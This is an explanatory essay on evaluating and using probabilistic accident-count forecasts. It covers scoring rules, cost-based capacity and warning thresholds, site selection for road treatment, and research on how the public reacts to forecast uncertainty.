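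They first simulated 100,000 short series from a normal distribution and compared the true distribution with one whose standard deviation was 15% too small. They judged both by the quantile score, which scores a level that the outcome should stay below with probability p. If the forecast level is q and the outcome is y, the penalty is

- 2 × (1 − p) × (q − y) when y is below q
- 2 × p × (y − q) when y is at or above q

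At the 99% level, the quantile score penalizes an outcome above the forecast 99 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Averaging this score over all quantile levels p gives the continuous version of the ranked probability score.

With four observations per series, the wrong distribution scored better than the true one in 91% of the series. Its 99% level was too low, but in most series no observation exceeded either forecast, so the lower level had the smaller penalty. In the few series with an extreme observation, the wrong distribution scored much worse. Ranks ignore the size of that difference. The mean score includes it, and it favoured the true distribution every time. The ranks still favoured the wrong distribution with 28 observations per series, but favoured the true one with 100.

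Corani and colleagues compared Poisson and negative binomial forecasts on 30,490 daily sales series from the M5 competition, with test periods of up to 28 days. At the 97.5% level, the Poisson had the better mean rank when the test period was short, and the negative binomial did when it was longer. At the 99.5% level, the Poisson had the better mean rank for every test length. The negative binomial had the better mean scaled score at both levels and every test length, with each of the three scales used. The two measures disagreed in the same way on two smaller sets of monthly series.

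Nobody knows the true distribution of real sales, so it is an assumption that the negative binomial was the right choice. The simulation makes that assumption credible, as does the ranks' movement towards the negative binomial as the test period grew. The two methods also agreed on some other scores, both selecting the negative binomial on the ranked probability score and the Poisson for the 75% and 83.5% levels.

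The same happens with the invented junction. Across 1,000 such junctions in one year, the Poisson forecast would have the better log score at about 640 but the worse average. It would have the better ranked probability score at only about 390, so counting wins under that score would favour the right model. Medians can mislead for the same reason as ranks. Skill scores, which divide a model's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible, can also mislead. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

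### Which rule should a forecaster use?

A strictly proper rule ranks the true distribution first in the long run, but every accident model is wrong in some way. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, and that no alternative method avoids this. The next table shows such a conflict at the invented junction, where the true distribution is negative binomial with a mean of 2 and α = 0.5. One forecaster has the right mean but the wrong spread, while the other uses a negative binomial with the right α but a mean of 3, which is 50% too high.

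| Expected penalty | Poisson, mean 2 | Negative binomial, mean 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2.01 | 1.96 |
| Ranked probability score | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 2.69 | 2.68 |
| Brier score, five or more accidents | 0.101 | 0.113 |

The forecast whose mean is 50% too high does better on the log score, because the Poisson forecast gives far too little probability to very high counts. The Poisson forecast does better on the ranked probability score and the Brier score. More data would only make each of these results more certain.

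People disagree about scoring rules partly because they disagree about what a forecast is for. The statistician José Bernardo argued that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they assigned to what happened, and the log score is essentially the only smooth proper rule that does this. Weather forecasters have preferred rules that give credit for near misses. A road authority might reasonably agree, since if seven accidents happen, a forecast of six is more useful than a forecast of none.

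*Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends the log score where it is available, because tests based on it tend to detect differences between forecasts more easily. However, if a forecaster builds a distribution from 10,000 simulated counts, the count that occurs may not be among them. It would then have a forecast probability of zero and an infinite log score. Averaging the Poisson formula over the simulated site averages avoids this problem, and the ranked probability score doesn't have it. Reporting several scores shows whether they favor different forecasts. *Fast Bayesian Estimation of Spatial Count Data Models* (2020) reports the log, ranked probability and Dawid–Sebastiani scores side by side for negative binomial models.

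An authority that cares most about very bad years can give more weight to high counts in the ranked probability score. Scoring only the junctions that turned out to have many accidents would reward a forecaster who predicted many accidents everywhere. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, another exists with almost the same expected score but a differently shaped extreme tail. So even with weighting, average scores cannot guarantee that a model is right about counts far beyond those in the data.

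The analyst also has to decide how large a difference matters. With tens of thousands of series, the Diebold–Mariano test can reject equality even when one model is only trivially better, and Corani and colleagues regard this as an open problem. They suggest setting a range of differences too small to matter and estimating the probability that the true difference falls inside it.

It is safer to make all these choices before seeing the results, because an analyst who tries enough rules and test periods can probably find a combination that favours a preferred model. Alim wrote down what to expect from the new earthquake data before running the forecasts, and three of those predictions were wrong. One was that the network's deviance would be within 3% of that of the linear model with separate constants, but it was 48% lower.

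## When do decisions need the distribution, and when is one number enough?

One number is enough when each accident adds the same amount to the total cost. The expected cost for a year is then that amount times the expected number of accidents, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Suppose an authority can afford one of two treatments at the invented junction, where it expects 2.0 injury accidents a year. Turning lanes cost £250,000 and prevent 19% of accidents, while new road markings cost £50,000 and prevent 10%. If an accident costs society £100,000 and both treatments last ten years, the expected benefit is £380,000 for the lanes and £200,000 for the markings. The markings are the better choice because their net benefit is £150,000, compared with £130,000 for the lanes. The Poisson and negative binomial forecasts give the same figures because they have the same mean.

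Road agencies compare treatments in much this way. Caltrans' *HSIP Analyzer Manual for BCR Applications* (2026) describes a form for Californian safety grants. Applicants enter their costs, the planned treatment and crash data, and the form calculates the ratio of benefits to costs. If accidents differ in severity, the analyst needs an expected count for each level of severity, but still doesn't need a distribution. The expected count does have to be a good estimate. An applicant who projected the crash count from an unusually bad year would exaggerate the benefit, because of regression to the mean.

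One number can also be enough for a large total, because chance matters less. For 1,000 junctions like the invented one, chance and hidden differences give the total a standard deviation of only 3%. But errors in the coefficients and the traffic forecast widen the 95% range to about 1,500 to 2,500 accidents, and an authority with a tight budget would want to know that range.

### Choosing capacity when a shortage costs more than a surplus

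Costs stop being proportional to the number of accidents when supplies can run out. Suppose every accident at the junction destroys a signal post, and a contractor has to buy the year's replacements in advance. An unused post costs a little to store, but a shortage leaves the junction without working signals.

Say the contractor has k posts and is considering one more. Write F(k) for the probability of at most k accidents. The extra post will be left over with probability F(k) and needed with probability 1 − F(k), so it pays for itself as long as

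shortage cost × [1 − F(k)] > surplus cost × F(k)

Rearranging this gives F(k) < shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost). The contractor should therefore stop at the smallest k for which

F(k) ≥ shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

If the two costs are equal, the right-hand side is 50% and the answer is the median, which is also the best prediction under absolute error. The table applies the rule to the junction's two forecasts.

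| Cost of a shortage, relative to a surplus | Probability to reach | Capacity, Poisson | Capacity, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 4 times | 80% | 3 | 3 |
| 9 times | 90% | 4 | 5 |
| 19 times | 95% | 5 | 6 |
| 99 times | 99% | 6 | 9 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 8 | 12 |

To have a 99% chance of having enough posts, the contractor needs 6 under the Poisson forecast and 9 under the negative binomial, although both predict 2.0 accidents. If the negative binomial is correct and each unused post costs 1, the expected cost is 8.3 for buying 9 posts and 11.8 for buying 6. It is 75 for a contractor who had only the point prediction and bought 2.

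When junctions share stock, the choice of distribution still matters, but proportionally less. At the 99% level, ten independent junctions with a common store need 37 posts under the negative binomial forecast and 31 under the Poisson. With separate stores, they would need 90 under the negative binomial.

Ambulance services face this kind of decision every hour. A call that arrives when no ambulance is free usually joins a queue (Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues, 2020, *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models*), so the harm rises sharply once calls exceed the available crews. Brown, Lerner and colleagues (2007), in *Are EMS Call Volume Predictions Based on Demand Pattern Analysis Accurate?*, tested three common ways of setting the number of crews in seven American ambulance systems. One method used the 90th percentile of the call counts for the same hour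 of the week, such as Mondays from 8 to 9, over 20 weeks. The other two used averages of the highest counts.

The researchers compared these figures with the actual calls in 61,152 later hours. The figures look poor as predictions of the number of calls. The 90th percentile was less than one call away from the actual number only 19% of the time, and the other methods did worse. The 90th percentile was too high in about three quarters of the hours, typically by three calls.

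But the 90th percentile is meant to be too high most of the time. As a staffing level, it fell short in 7% of hours, within its target of at most 10%, while the other two methods fell short in 4%. By the rule above, the 90th percentile is the right choice if being one crew short is nine times as bad as having one crew idle. Brown and colleagues leave that judgement to each community. The percentage of hours with a shortage doesn't measure how large the shortages were. In the worst one, calls exceeded the 90th percentile by 20, and the researchers could not tell whether a single disaster had caused it.

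### When to act on a warning

Some decisions have only two options, such as whether to treat a road before a possible frost. If treatment costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise follow from ice, treating is cheaper on average whenever

probability of ice > C / L

In *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting for Winter Road Maintenance*, Berrocal, Raftery and colleagues applied this rule to Interstate 90 where it crosses the mountains of Washington State. Treating the road cost about $100,000 a day, and they assumed an untreated icy day would lose $1 million, so the threshold was 10%. They built a model that turned a standard weather forecast into a probability of ice, then compared three ways of deciding over 275 days in two winters.

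| Way of deciding | Days treated | Icy days left untreated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if the point forecast shows ice | 110 | 35 | $46.0 million |
| Treat every day | 275 | 0 | $27.5 million |
| Treat if the probability of ice is above 10% | 212 | 2 | $23.2 million |

The point forecast was right about ice on 198 of the 275 days. The probability rule treated the road on 111 days without ice and missed ice on two, so it was right on only 162 days. It still cost half as much as the point forecast, because a missed icy day cost ten times as much as an unnecessary treatment. Correcting the point forecast's average error saved only $0.1 million.

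The savings depend on some simplifications. The researchers had no direct observations of the road surface, so they counted a day as icy if at least one of ten weather stations recorded rain or snow at or below freezing. They also assumed that treatment always worked. Published estimates of the loss ran from $1 million to $18 million a day, and at the top of that range the threshold would be below 1%, so the best policy would be to treat on nearly every day.

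A point forecast can rank two places in the wrong order of frost risk. In slides by the Met Office (2018), the forecast minimum road temperature was 3°C in Norfolk and 0.5°C in Herefordshire. Yet the probability of a temperature below freezing was higher in Norfolk, at 10% compared with 0% in Herefordshire, because the Norfolk forecast was much less certain.

The same rule applies to accident counts. Suppose the authority can prepare for a year with five or more accidents at the invented junction for £8,000, and being unprepared for one would cost £100,000. It should then prepare if the probability of such a year is above 8%. The expected count is 2.0 under both forecasts, but the probability is 5.3% under the Poisson and 10.9% under the negative binomial. The authority should therefore prepare only if it believes the negative binomial forecast, and it can't make that decision from the expected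 count alone.

### Choosing which sites to treat

Many road programmes choose sites whose recorded crash count meets a threshold. The Australian Government's *Black Spot site eligibility* rules require at least three casualty crashes in five years at an urban junction, or two at a regional or rural one. The benefit must also be at least twice the cost. Transport for NSW's *AGBS Program 2026/27 FAQs* (2025) give the same urban threshold for the 2026/27 round.

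Chance has a large effect on which junctions reach three crashes in five years. Suppose a city has 900 ordinary junctions that average one crash in that period and 100 dangerous ones that average three. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, about 72 ordinary junctions and 58 dangerous ones will have three or more crashes. More than half of the junctions that reach three are therefore ordinary, and about 42 dangerous junctions do not reach it.

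The distribution turns each record into a probability that the junction is dangerous.

| Crashes in five years | Probability that the junction is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | 79% |

If a detailed inspection costs £2,000 and saves an average of £10,000 at a dangerous junction but nothing at an ordinary one, it is worthwhile when the chance that the junction is dangerous exceeds 20%. The authority should then inspect every junction with three or more crashes, which matches the Australian rule. But that match depends on the share of junctions that are dangerous. If only 2% were, a junction with three crashes would have a 7% chance of being dangerous, and inspecting it would cost more than it saved on average.

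If a treatment's benefit is proportional to the number of accidents, the authority needs only each junction's expected count, updated with that junction's own record by empirical Bayes. But to calculate the update, it must know how much junctions differ, which α measures. For a junction with an expected count of 1 and a record of 3 accidents, the updated mean is 1.2 if α is 0.1 and 2.0 if α is 1.

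The Australian programme applies a benefit–cost test as well as the crash threshold. The research organisation NTRO (2025) reports that the latest guidelines also let councils nominate sites without a crash record if a risk assessment supports them. Some of the 42 dangerous junctions could be nominated this way.

### Do people want more than one number?

Forecasters often say that their readers want a single figure, and some evidence supports this. In *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed inflation forecasts in several formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. Both groups found a plain line the easiest to understand. The public rated it 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for a fan chart, which adds shaded bands with a 70% or 90% chance of containing the actual inflation rate.

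But people found the plain line easy partly because they assumed things it did not show. It gave no information about uncertainty, and half of the public correctly answered that they could not tell how uncertain it was, while the other half thought there was little uncertainty. When asked for the probability that inflation would fall within a certain range, almost none of the public recognised that the plain line did not show this, whereas about half of those who saw a fan chart gave the right answer. About 80% of the public could identify the most likely value in both formats, so the bands did not hide the main forecast.

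The same researchers then tested how people respond when a forecast turns out wrong. About 1,600 people predicted inflation, saw a central bank's forecast as either a line or a fan chart, and revised their predictions after seeing the outcome. Before the outcome, those who had seen the line were closer to the bank's forecast by 0.03 percentage points. When inflation then came in far above the forecast and moved away from the bank's longer-term forecast, the fan-chart group was closer by 0.25 points. This advantage was no longer distinguishable from chance once the bank had issued a new forecast.

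An accident forecaster has even more reason to prepare readers for misses, because a correct prediction of 2 misses the count in most years.

### Do ranges damage trust?

Officials also worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. Some read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others read the same figure with a numerical range, or with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

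Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, which used a real article on the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on readers' trust in the figure or the statisticians.

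Those figures described the present or the past, but Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also tested a forecast. In May 2020 they told people in Britain that COVID-19 was expected to cause about 591 deaths a day in the coming week. Adding "range between 371 and 1081" did not detectably lower trust in the number or in the people who produced it. A larger study, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, tested a current statistic. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source.

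Average reactions to ranges can hide the people who react badly. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered general trust in scientists. The evidence still favours giving a range over a vague warning.

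A more serious problem is that people may ignore the range. The readers who saw 371 to 1,081 rated the forecast no more uncertain than did those who saw only 591. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. Ranges may do little harm to trust partly because people don't pay much attention to them.

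Fan charts slightly but measurably increased people's sense of uncertainty. When McMahon and colleagues asked participants for bounds that would almost certainly include the true value, most gave a range narrower than the middle half of past inflation figures. Seeing a fan chart widened these ranges by only about 5% of the width of that middle half. Leffrang and Müller (2025), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*, call earlier experiments on showing uncertainty inconclusive. In their experiment with 239 people, forecasting performance did not simply improve as the charts showed more uncertainty, but they still recommend prediction intervals.

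None of these experiments tested accident forecasts or road engineers, but they suggest that an authority should not count on readers to work out what to do from a range. The Interstate 90 rule avoids this difficulty because the road manager only has to compare one probability with one threshold.

### When the distribution is wrong

A distribution can make a bad model look more trustworthy than it is. In *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment*, producing a distribution did not by itself make the probabilities more accurate. One version of the paper's network, which output a distribution of crash risk from satellite images at a single scale, had a calibration error of 0.173. An ordinary network that used the same kind of images but output a single probability had an error of 0.101. The full version, which used images at several scales, did better than both,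 with an error of 0.088.

Bad probabilities can also be expensive. The Interstate 90 study included probabilities taken directly from eight weather simulations whose results were too similar. Using them to decide whether to treat the road cost $31.1 million over the two winters, more than treating it every day but much less than the $46.0 million cost of using the point forecast.

The risk of assuming the wrong distribution remains when a forecast gives only one number. A contractor who buys signal posts on the basis of "2.0" still has to guess how far the count might rise, and nobody can check that guess if it isn't written down. The forecaster can at least test a stated distribution against later counts and see how much a decision depends on it. If the Poisson and negative binomial forecasts seem equally likely to be right, the contractor can average their probabilities, which gives 8 posts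 at the 99% level.

Some doubts are hard to put into numbers, such as whether next year's roads will resemble those in the data. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that little is known about how people react when experts admit this kind of uncertainty. Vague statements of uncertainty did badly in the trust experiments, so a forecaster would probably do better to name the particular doubt and, where possible, show how it would change the forecast.

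### What a small authority can manage

A small authority may have no statistician and too few accidents to check a model. If it had 20 junctions like the invented one, it would expect 0.7 junctions a year to have seven or more accidents under the negative binomial forecast and 0.09 under the Poisson. It could wait years without learning which forecast was right.

An authority with a fitted negative binomial model already has α, and a spreadsheet can use α and the expected count to calculate the probability of each count. Finding a model to trust is harder, but small authorities can share that work. A National Academies report on the reliability of crash prediction models lists the *Calibrator*, a Federal Highway Administration tool for adjusting an existing model to local data and assessing it. Neighbouring authorities can also pool data from their junctions to check the spread, if they record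 accidents in the same way.

Researchers have already forecast ambulance demand using ranges as well as single numbers. *Forecasting the daily demand for emergency medical ambulances in England and Wales* (2023) compared 14 standard methods and a simple benchmark to find one that any ambulance service could adopt. The researchers chose methods familiar to the National Health Service and judged them by their average error and by how often actual demand fell within their 80% and 95% intervals. In *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting in Emergency Medical Services*, Rostami-Tabar and Hyndman (2024) produced both point forecasts and distributions for a British ambulance service. Their national, regional and local forecasts add up consistently.

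An authority with little time can limit its use of the full distribution to decisions that depend on the spread of possible counts. If it only wants to compare the average benefits of two treatments, a well-calibrated expected count is enough.

### What a forecast report should contain

A short report can give readers what they need for most decisions. For the invented junction, with the negative binomial forecast and an imaginary record, it might contain four entries:

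- **Expected count:** 2.0 injury accidents in the year, if traffic is as forecast.
- **Interval for the count:** 0 to 6 accidents, with a probability of 96%.
- **Probability of the event that matters:** 11% for five or more accidents.
- **Record of past forecasts:** last year, the interval contained the count at 958 of 1,000 similar junctions, when the model implied 965. Five or more accidents happened at 117 junctions, when the model implied 109.

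The interval has to be for the count itself, not for the expected count, and the report should give the interval's actual probability, 96%, instead of a nominal 95%.

The choice of event depends on the reader's decision, so the forecaster should ask about that decision before writing the report. Readers with different costs will need different thresholds, so the forecaster can also attach the probability of every count, which takes only a few more lines. The contractor with the signal posts, for example, could not find the 99% level from the four entries alone.

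The record is useful only if it includes every forecast and the date it was made. A forecaster who can choose which past forecasts to show can easily find some that came close.
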